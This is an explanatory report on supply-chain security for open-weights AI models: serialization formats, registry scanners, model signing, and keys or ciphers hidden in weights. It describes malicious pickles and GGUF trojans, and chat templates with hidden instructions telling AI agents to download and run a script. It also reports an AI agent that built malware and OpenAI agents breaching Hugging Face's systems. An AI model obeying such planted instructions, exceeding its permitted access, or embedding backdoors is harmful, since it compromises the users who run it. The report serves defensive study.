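# Provenance, license and security review of open-weights AI models, and the missing check for cryptographic content

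## What an open-weights model file contains and how it reaches a user

An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the license allows people to do with them. Examples are Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most users get such models from a model registry, a service that stores and distributes them. The best-known registry, the Hugging Face Hub, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026. A company can run a downloaded model on its own machines, alter it and build it into a product. The download contains several gigabytes of parameters, and sometimes program code, that people outside the company produced.

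Several groups check the models that organizations download. Registries scan the files for malware, and some developers sign their releases. Lawyers read the licenses, and procurement staff ask about provenance, meaning who made the model, from what and how. *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration* (Campbell, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, argues that nobody searches the model's weights for cryptographic keys or ciphers. Whether that gap matters depends on what the files contain and what each check can detect.

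### What the numbers do

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and adds another number called the bias. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the result is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. Many networks then apply a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive result unchanged, so this unit outputs 0. With a bias of 4, it would output 2. A layer consists of many units, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next.

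A model's weights and biases together are its parameters, though people in the field usually call them all "weights". Training sets their values, which then stay fixed unless someone changes them, and people often do. Fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on new examples, for instance to make a general model better at customer service. Quantization rounds them to save space, so a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.7. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantization can let it run on a good laptop instead of a server.

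### The parts of a model artifact

Software can't run a model from its parameters alone. It also needs the number of layers, the method for turning text into numbers and the format for laying out a conversation. The files containing the parameters and this information together make up the model artifact.

| Part | What it is | Can it run as code? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers, in blocks called tensors | Depends on the file format |
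| Configuration | Text giving the number and size of layers and other settings | It should not |
| Tokenizer | Text: a vocabulary for cutting sentences into numbered pieces | Usually not, though some models bring their own tokenizer code |
| Chat template | Text that is also a small program | Yes, inside a template interpreter |
| Custom Python files | Code | Yes, once the user allows it |
| Model card and license | Text for people to read | No |

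The Python files are included because a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to ship the code that defines it, or every user would have to rewrite that code. DeepSeek-R1's repository contains such a file. A user who loads the model with the setting `trust_remote_code=True` downloads the Python and runs it with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. These are a small share of what the platforms host, but a registry that banned custom code would lose some of its best-known models.

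A chat template converts a conversation into the format of markers and text that the model saw in training. Developers write it in Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and variables. NobodyWho, which makes a library for running models locally, reported in its May 2026 post *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is a script of about 250 lines, and that the software runs it every time somebody adds a message.

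Even a model's plain-text files can be harmful if the program that reads them is flawed. In 2026 Pluto Security, a security company, disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models. One malicious entry in a model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run an attacker's code, even if the user had refused custom code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* limits the flaw to versions from 4.56.0 on with an optional package installed. By that account, users were exposed for about six months, until March 2026. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a milder flaw in some versions of the same library, which saved a model's Python file to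 disk before asking the user for consent.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Whether the weights themselves can run as code depends on the serialization format, the file format in which somebody saved the model.

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, long used it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction imports a function and another calls it, so whoever writes the file can make the loading program call nearly anything. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a doctored file that prints a taunting message when loaded and then returns the expected data, so an attacker who left out the message could run code without the user noticing.

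Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that danger. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows in plain text and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers. For example, if the header lists a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256, its data is 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, at the stated position. The software loading the file has no instructions to carry out. The format also forbids gaps between tensors, which makes it harder to hide another file inside.

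The AI organizations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit of safetensors. The audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The auditors' report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), lists one finding of arbitrary code execution, but it was in a utility that converted older PyTorch files, not in the format itself.

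GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. A safetensors model usually comes with separate text files, while GGUF stores the settings, tokenizer, chat template and tensors in one file. As in safetensors, the tensors are plain numbers, and loading them involves no pickle-style instructions. However, the chat template is a program, and it is stored in the same file as the weights. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, also raises the possibility of later storing the model's computation graph (the operations that combine the tensors) in the file.

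The "safe" in safetensors therefore has a narrow meaning. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes it as the absence of executable content, which is a real improvement over pickle. But Hugging Face states that the library does not check tensor values, so a file whose numbers are random or encode a password is still valid safetensors.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and ciphers

Four ideas from cryptography come up in nearly every check on a model.

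A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one weight out of 8 billion, gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Public and private keys come in pairs. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.

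A digital signature uses that pair to show who approved a file. Suppose the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the hash, 4. If somebody swaps the file for one whose hash is 5, the check fails. In this example, an outsider could work out the private key by noticing that 33 = 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which ordinary computers cannot factor. A large quantum computer could, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines.

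A symmetric cipher uses one secret key both to scramble a message and to unscramble it. The standard one is AES, and its 128-bit version works on blocks of 16 bytes. The US standard for AES, FIPS 197, prints a worked example, with each byte written as two characters:

- key: 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
- message: 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
- result: 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a

Anyone with the key can turn the result back into the message. Any correct implementation of AES must reproduce that third line exactly, so the example is a useful test.

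### From the developer to the company that runs it

ggml gives Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B-F16.gguf as an example of a file name, and it contains a small family history. Meta trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Nous Research, another developer, fine-tuned it into Hermes 2 Pro. Somebody then converted the result to GGUF with 16-bit numbers ("F16"), and others could go on to make 4-bit versions. A company that downloads one of these is at the end of a line of at least three sets of hands.

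Meta, the developer at the start of the chain, knows the most about the model. It picks the license, writes the documentation, and can publish hashes and sign the files. The model then goes to a registry such as Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* lists malware scanning, pickle scanning, a search for leaked secrets such as passwords, and scanners from two outside firms, Protect AI and JFrog. These scans look mainly for harmful code, which is a reasonable focus because malware has turned up on registries. However, Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside weight files is not always malicious.

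The chain restarts when someone modifies the model. Fine-tuning by Nous Research changes the parameters, as does quantizing, so the hash changes and any signature on the original no longer matches. Each new publisher can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who signed it. The registry scans the new upload just as it scanned the old one. Information about the parent mostly carries over only if people choose to record it. GGUF has fields for the parent model, the license and the person who did the quantizing, but ggml makes none of them compulsory. The file name doesn't help software much either. The specification's own parsing of this file name treats "Hermes 2 Pro Llama 3" as a single model name, so a person has to identify the parent.

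The company is the last to receive the model and has the most to check. It can compare hashes, verify signatures, trace the model's ancestry, read the licenses of the model and its parents, and put the model through procurement review. It may also keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in a system. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes entries for the SHA-256 hash of every weight, configuration and tokenizer file, along with the signature, license and quantization method. A company can use those entries to tell exactly which file it has and who released it, but not what the numbers in the file encode.

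Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways to attack this chain. An attacker can copy a good model, add harmful code and upload it as an improved version; hijack a trusted account; or alter the files on their way to the user, for example in a mirror or a cache. A signature protects well against changes made in transit. It does little against a harmful copy, because the attacker can validly sign that copy under their own name. Its value against a hijacked account depends on whether the hijacker also has the signing key.

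Mistakes at any point are hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

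### What counts as cryptographic content

In this report, cryptographic content means either key material stored in a model's weights or a cryptographic function that the weights compute. A key could sit unused among the parameters until someone who knows its location reads it out. An AES-128 key is 16 bytes long, a billionth of the 16 billion bytes in a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters. In the second case, the network's own arithmetic does the encrypting, as in a network Campbell built that computes AES.

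All this is separate from the cryptography that protects a model from outside. A hash or signature verifies the file's bytes, whatever they contain. If a developer hides a key in the weights and then signs the release, the signature will still verify for everyone who downloads the file. Campbell bases the threat on this point, because access controls keep strangers from altering a model but don't stop a supplier who is entitled to publish it from putting something extra inside. A password left in the configuration file is a different problem, because it is text and a search for leaked secrets has a fair chance of finding it.

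*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), presented at Eurocrypt 2026, a leading cryptography conference, also examines how to give neural networks cryptographic functions on purpose. Its examples include decrypting an encrypted input and checking that an input is authorized, which a developer might want for legitimate reasons, as well as embedding a secret backdoor. Finding a cipher in a model's weights would therefore not prove bad intent. Campbell does not claim that any model in use contains one.

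## What model registries scan for

The Hugging Face Hub runs five checks on uploaded files: its own scans for malware, pickle code and secrets, and outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) names only the company's own three scans. Protect AI joined in October 2024 and JFrog in March 2025, and Hugging Face still listed all five checks in late August 2026.

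These checks protect downloaders from harmful code and uploaders from leaking passwords. They don't test how a model behaves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the Hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed. Content policy, rather than file scanning, determines whether such models may stay.

### Malware scanning

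The Hub scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that compares a file's bytes with patterns from known malware. Antivirus makers call these patterns signatures, but they are unrelated to digital signatures.

Within a few minutes, each file gets a badge, either "ok" or "infected". A missing badge doesn't mean the file passed, because the file may still be queued or the scan may have failed. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository, and Hugging Face advises the owner to delete the file. Hugging Face's example of the warning is on mcpotato/42-eicar-street, a fake malicious repository.

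Hugging Face describes a warning on a web page rather than a block. A script that downloads models automatically never opens that page.

ClamAV can detect an old Windows virus in a repository, but it has no pattern for a newly written program. Hugging Face states that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, so the Hub scans for those separately.

### How a scanner reads a pickle without running it

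Python loads a pickle by running its instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from at the top. Hugging Face gives the example of a file that stores one sentence. Its five instructions, all harmless, give the format version, give the length, put the sentence on the stack, save it for later use, and stop the loading.

A model file also has to import and call functions to rebuild its tensors. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL put an imported function on the stack, other instructions add its inputs, and REDUCE runs the function and puts the result back on the stack.

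A pickle file can only name functions that already exist on the user's machine, not contain new ones. It can still run arbitrary code, because one of those functions is Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any text as a program, and the file can supply the text.

A scanner can detect this without loading the file. Python's standard pickletools module lists a pickle's instructions without running them. Picklescan, the open-source scanner that the Hub uses, reads the instructions, collects the names of the functions that the file imports and checks them against a list of dangerous ones. For example, `exec` is dangerous, while the PyTorch function for rebuilding tensors is normal. The Hub scans every uploaded pickle file this way, shows the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

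The scan's reliability depends on how complete the list is. Hugging Face maintains its list on a best-effort basis and warns users that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". Its documentation also suggests that the Hub could instead approve certain imports and flag any file that uses others. This would catch dangerous functions missing from the current list, but it would also flag harmless files that use functions not yet approved.

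A scanner can also treat a file differently from the software that loads it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that Picklescan missed two malicious models on the Hub, which the security company ReversingLabs found in early 2025. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python executes instructions as it reads them. Hugging Face quickly removed both models after ReversingLabs reported them.

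ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, reads pickle files as well as H5 and SavedModel, two formats used with TensorFlow, according to Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes both Picklescan and ModelScan as tools that check for dangerous imports. A tensor of plain numbers has no imports, so such a tool has nothing to report. Campbell tested this with two scanners.

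Hugging Face recommends using safetensors instead of pickle files in production. When a model's weights are in safetensors format, the pickle scan has no weight file to examine.

### Secrets scanning

Developers sometimes accidentally publish code that contains a password or access key. To catch this, the Hub runs the open-source tool TruffleHog on every upload, as Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains. TruffleHog searches for text that looks like a credential, tries it on the service it belongs to, and marks it as verified if the login works. Hugging Face emails the owner only about verified secrets, but notes that unverified ones may also be real, since a network error can make verification fail.

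Emailing the owner doesn't remove the secret from the file. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, has since scanned all 187 million files in the Hub's public datasets. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The figure comes from a vendor, covers datasets rather than models, and may include files older than the Hub's scanning. Even so, it suggests that many owners never got an email or didn't act on it.

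Hugging Face lists encryption keys among the things that TruffleHog looks for, but TruffleHog almost certainly wouldn't detect one in a model's weights. It depends on secrets having a recognizable form. Hugging Face's own access tokens start with "hf_", for example, and a private key saved as text usually has a header line identifying it. An AES key among billions of weights has no such marker. Even if TruffleHog found the key, it couldn't verify it, because there is no service to log in to.

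It is less clear whether TruffleHog opens the weight files. Hugging Face's 2024 post gives the command as `trufflehog filesystem`, which scans the files in a folder, so the tool may read some of the weight files' bytes. But Hugging Face presents the check as a search for secrets in code and describes no step that reads tensors as numbers.

### The outside scanners

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks the files in public repositories. Hugging Face credits it with catching attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. Findings appear as alerts on the model's page, and Protect AI publishes longer reports in its own database.

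Guardian flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code does. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) defends this policy by arguing that inspecting the code isn't enough to clear it, because attackers can make harmful code look harmless.

JFrog takes nearly the opposite approach and, according to Hugging Face, built its scanner to reduce false alarms. The scanner extracts the code from a model file, decompiles it if necessary and analyzes what it would do. According to JFrog (2025), it also reads configuration files and covers GGUF models that can run code when used, not just when loaded. The Hub displays the verdict next to the file, and JFrog's website gives the reasons, including those for dismissing an alarm.

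Both companies also look for architectural backdoors. Some formats, such as ONNX and SavedModel, store a model's computation graph along with its weights, and an attacker can add operations to the graph that change the output when a certain input arrives. Among the things registry scanners look for, these backdoors are the closest to a hidden cipher, because the harm lies in what the model computes rather than in a program that comes with it. But the evidence of such a backdoor is in the graph, which a safetensors file doesn't contain, and a cipher made of ordinary layers wouldn't need any unusual operations.

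### False alarms and misses

Most of the published figures on scanner errors come from companies that sell scanners, so they need some caution.

JFrog examined every model on the Hub that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. Many of the alarms came from `getattr`, a Python function that looks up an object's attribute by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but image-recognition models also use it for routine work.

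JFrog found a similar problem with TensorFlow models. Scanners were marking any model as "suspicious" if it had a Lambda layer, a component that can hold Python code. More than 28,000 models on the Hub had that label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog argues that people learn to ignore the label, which seems plausible.

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about one flagged model for every 27 repositories. A flagged model does not necessarily contain an attack, because Guardian, the company's scanner, treats the ability to run code as a problem in itself. JFrog would probably call many of the same findings false alarms. The two companies seem to disagree more about what deserves a warning than about what the files contain.

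Misses are harder to count, since nobody has a full list of the malicious models. JFrog gives two examples from the Hub. Existing scanners had marked one model as safe, although loading it made the user's machine fetch and load a different, malicious model. The other model opened the Windows calculator, a traditional way to prove that a file can run commands, but it got only the "suspicious" label that thousands of harmless models also had. Trail of Bits, which makes a competing scanner, wrote in September 2025 that people downloading models had "little to no protection" against malicious files.

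An attacker can also leave the weights alone and put the harmful code in an ordinary script. In May 2026, CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The copy had an almost identical model card and included a Python file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The security company HiddenLayer, which investigated the case, thought somebody might have inflated the download count. According to Claw Times, it also found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. The real number of victims could therefore be far below 244,000.

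### The malicious models of November 2026

Two reports in the same week of November showed what was still getting onto the Hub with all five checks in place.

JFrog published the first of these reports on November 24, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings. A new account had uploaded a fake Llama model that day, and the model's files stole credentials from any machine that loaded it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

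Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test run triggered the code, which sent the agent's API key and database password to a repository on the Hub. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a "Mistral" model with no weights, so the pickle scan had nothing to examine. The Hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

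Users' own software could provide some protection against the code in the fake Llama model, which was in custom Python files, two pickle files and the chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block such pickles by default, and the Transformers library renders chat templates in a restricted environment. The Python files would still have run for anyone who had allowed custom code.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on November 27, describes a much larger search. For the open-source security project Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. The number of people affected may be lower, since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

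Two of the five models came from an account named Mir2k. Each file contained, after the last tensor, a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything after the last tensor, so the models worked normally. On November 26 the account changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a line of code that started the program. The other three models, from an account named timdedid, had no such program, but their chat templates contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

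The safetensors format leaves no room for an attacker to add a program after the last tensor, but the attacker can still tamper with the model's chat template.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,488 downloads for one Mir2k model, 458 for the other, and a combined 482 for the three timdedid models. All five were advertised as "uncensored", so the people most at risk were those looking for a model without safety filters.

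Five models out of 3.27 million is a tiny share. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so even among those the share is about one in 45,000. But a search like this finds only the kinds of attack its author knew how to recognize, so five is a minimum.

The Mir2k account uploaded its five models on November 22 and 24, and despite the Hub's own checks, all of them were still online on November 27. Düzgün also warns that antivirus engines don't detect the hidden program in one of the two files. The German news site KIberblick confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another registry, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, by matching the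 SHA-256 hash listed on Ollama to the one in Düzgün's analysis.

Düzgün has released a tool, gguf-radar, that finds such additions and rebuilds a clean file with the weights unchanged. This works well for malware stored next to the weights, but it would not remove a key stored in the weights themselves.

### Registries that can refuse a model

Some companies put a private registry, such as the one Cloudsmith sells, between their developers and the Hub. Cloudsmith describes a policy that rejects any model that Hugging Face's own scan hasn't marked as safe, so the file never reaches a developer's machine. On the Hub, the same result would only produce a warning, which a developer could ignore and an automated script wouldn't detect.

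The stricter rule still depends on Hugging Face's scan, so it lets through whatever that scan misses. If JFrog's 96% figure is roughly right, the rule also blocks many harmless models. A company with such a policy needs someone to review the rejections, or its developers will look for ways around the rule.

Public registries also differ in how they treat hosted apps, which run a model on the registry's own servers. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared Hugging Face with Replicate and ModelScope. Hugging Face lets developers build an app on any software image, while ModelScope restricts them to its official images. The researchers examined 972,546 apps across the three platforms and found 27 with embedded backdoors, some of which had been there for over a year.

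### The July intrusion and the Nvidia deal

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during security testing. OpenAI later published a report on how this happened, which Underhill describes in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026). An intruder in a registry might be able to alter a popular model after it has passed its scans. Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or its software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A developer's digital signature on a model's files would let users check for themselves whether the files had changed since they were signed.

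An open-weights model also proved useful in investigating the attack. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the analysis. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, on its own machines.

The intrusion doesn't appear to have changed the checks on uploaded files. Hugging Face's documentation listed the same five in July and in late August. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face went beyond these checks for the repositories connected to the incident, uploading all their files to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs.

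On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the Hub would remain open to models from every developer. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026), he thought Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. The article reports no specific plans for the scanners.

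### What each check reads

Only the malware scan covers every file, and it treats a tensor as a string of bytes to compare with known malware.

| Check | Parts of the artifact it reads | What triggers a finding | Does it interpret the values in tensors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan (ClamAV) | Every file | Bytes that match known malware | No |
| Pickle scan (Picklescan) | Pickled files, usually weights | An import that looks dangerous | No |
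| Secrets scan (TruffleHog) | Code and other text; possibly the raw bytes of other files | Text that looks like a credential; an email follows only if it works | No |
| Protect AI (Guardian) | Model files in pickle, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and other formats | Any ability to run code, or a backdoor in the computation graph | Protect AI describes no such step |
| JFrog | Model files, including GGUF, and configuration files | Evidence that code in the files is harmful, or a backdoor in the computation graph | JFrog describes no such step |

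## How model files are signed and verified

Digital signatures can show whether a file is the one its developer released, which scanning for harmful code can't do. Since 2025, developers have had a common format for signing AI models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, publishes it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format works with any type of model file and models of any size.

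### One signature for many files

A model artifact can have a dozen files or more. If the developer signed each one separately, users would have to check every signature, and somebody could still combine genuine files from different versions. Every signature would verify, but the mixture might not work as intended. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason for signing the whole set at once.

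OMS does so in five steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file, usually with SHA-256. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them, such as a public key or certificate, in a separate file called a bundle. The model files stay as they were.
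5. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list.

Suppose a toy model has three files, each containing one word. After the developer signs it, an attacker changes one letter in the weights file.

| File | Word when signed | Hash in the manifest | Word on the user's disk | Recomputed hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
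| model.safetensors | hello | 2cf24dba… | Hello | 185f8db3… | No |
| config.json | world | 486ea462… | world | 486ea462… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | test | 9f86d081… | test | 9f86d081… | Yes |

Verification fails, even though two of the three files are fine. The attacker could try to hide the change by writing 185f8db3… into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the developer's signature on the manifest would no longer verify. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid but come from the wrong signer, so the user's software must also check the signer's identity against the one expected.

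Verification should also detect missing and extra files. In Red Hat's example, deleting the configuration file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model leads to a "Signature mismatch" error. Nvidia's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to instruction packages for AI agents, recommends that strict verification also fail if someone adds an unsigned file. Otherwise an attacker could add a malicious Python script without changing the signed weights.

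### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The simplest way to sign a model is with a private key that the developer generates and keeps. Users then need the matching public key from a source they trust, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the public key on a download page can make a fake model pass verification. Users also have to trust the developer to keep the private key secret, possibly for years.

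A certificate authority helps with the first problem by checking who owns a public key and signing a certificate that says so. Users need only the authority's root certificate, and a large company can run an authority for its internal models. But a thief with the developer's private key can still sign as the developer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software had a valid signature.

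Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log that people can add to but not rewrite, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired. An automated training system can sign models the same way, using its own identity.

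| Method | What the user needs | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Held key | The developer's public key | That the key belongs to the developer and nobody has stolen the private half |
| Certificate | The root certificate of an authority | The authority's identity checks, and that nobody has stolen the developer's private key |
| Sigstore | The signer's expected identity, such as an email address, and the login provider | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and the security of the developer's account |

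Sigstore recommends its own method as the default for every machine learning pipeline. Developers don't have to guard a key, but someone who steals their login can sign models as them. The public log lets a company find models signed in its name without permission, but only if someone checks it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS software, tells signers to monitor the log and describes a tool for doing so as still in development.

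### Who signs models

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model that it publishes itself in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can download the signatures and check them.

It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs ordinary uploads. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) announces that Google and its partners integrated OMS into both NGC and Kaggle, but it describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and its features as a "prototyped implementation". This is evidence that the method can work on Kaggle.

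In the prototype, the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Developers wouldn't have to learn anything new, which would probably increase adoption more than any improvement in the cryptography. But someone who hijacks an account can also get valid signatures for the models they upload.

None of the Hugging Face Hub's five checks on uploads verifies a model signature. In April 2025, Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face among its hopes. That October, the signing software's maintainers labeled version 1.1.1 as alpha.

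### Whether anyone checks the signature

A signature only protects users if someone verifies it. CoSAI recommends verifying a model's signature right after download and again just before loading the model, since the files could change in between. It also recommends that registries check signatures on upload.

The software that runs models in data centers mostly doesn't verify model signatures. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can refuse to start a program whose signature doesn't verify, but the model is usually downloaded separately, after that check. In KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, a helper program downloads the weights from a storage service or registry each time a new copy of the service starts. Kubernetes has by then approved the service without checking the weights, so the service starts even if an attacker has replaced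 them.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) concludes that enforcing signatures at this point "remains manual". An administrator can install a Sigstore tool that adds a check to selected services, and Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products. An administrator can also package the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for programs, so that Kubernetes can check it before starting the service. However, current tools need custom configuration for that, and most models on KServe come as loose files.

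Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's helper program. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. As the proposal's author, he has an interest in showing that existing tools fall short, though he has published his test code and data.

The proposal addresses two attacks by someone who controls the storage. The attacker can delete the signature file, so in strict mode the service does not start if the signature is missing. The attacker can also replace a model with an older version that the developer signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, and the old signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the company has to specify the expected model, its signer and, where possible, its version.

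Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* shows a similar gap even where signatures exist. NIM, Nvidia's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which catches damaged downloads, but customers have to verify the signature themselves in a separate step.

### The cost of hashing a large model

Software has to read every byte of a model to verify it, which could delay a service that needs to start quickly. Kliukovkin measured the delay using files the size of real models. A 140-gigabyte download took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, for a total of about 57 minutes.

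The difference arises because the test machine had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it had to read the whole file back from a fairly slow disk before hashing it. A faster disk would shorten the second pass, but hashing during the download almost eliminates the extra time. These figures cover only the hashing. Checking a Sigstore signature may also involve contacting outside servers, which Kliukovkin didn't measure.

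*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and tens of minutes for one close to a terabyte. To reduce that time, the paper proposes hashing on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

Their estimates are not quite consistent. They also put the time for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each at 50 to 100 hours, which is 18 to 36 seconds per model. At that speed, 100 gigabytes would take about a minute. Both researchers work at Intel, which makes the hardware their design uses. A GPU wouldn't have sped up Kliukovkin's second pass much, because the data would still have had to be read from the disk.

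A better argument for the GPU proposal is that checking the weights on the GPU would leave attackers less time to tamper with them. When the main processor checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine's memory could alter the weights between the two steps. Full protection depends on secure links between processors and GPUs, which Spoczynski and Melara describe as a future hardware feature.

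### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key or identity signed these exact bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless or that the model is accurate or fair. CoSAI makes the same point about performance, fairness and robustness, which it tells developers to test separately.

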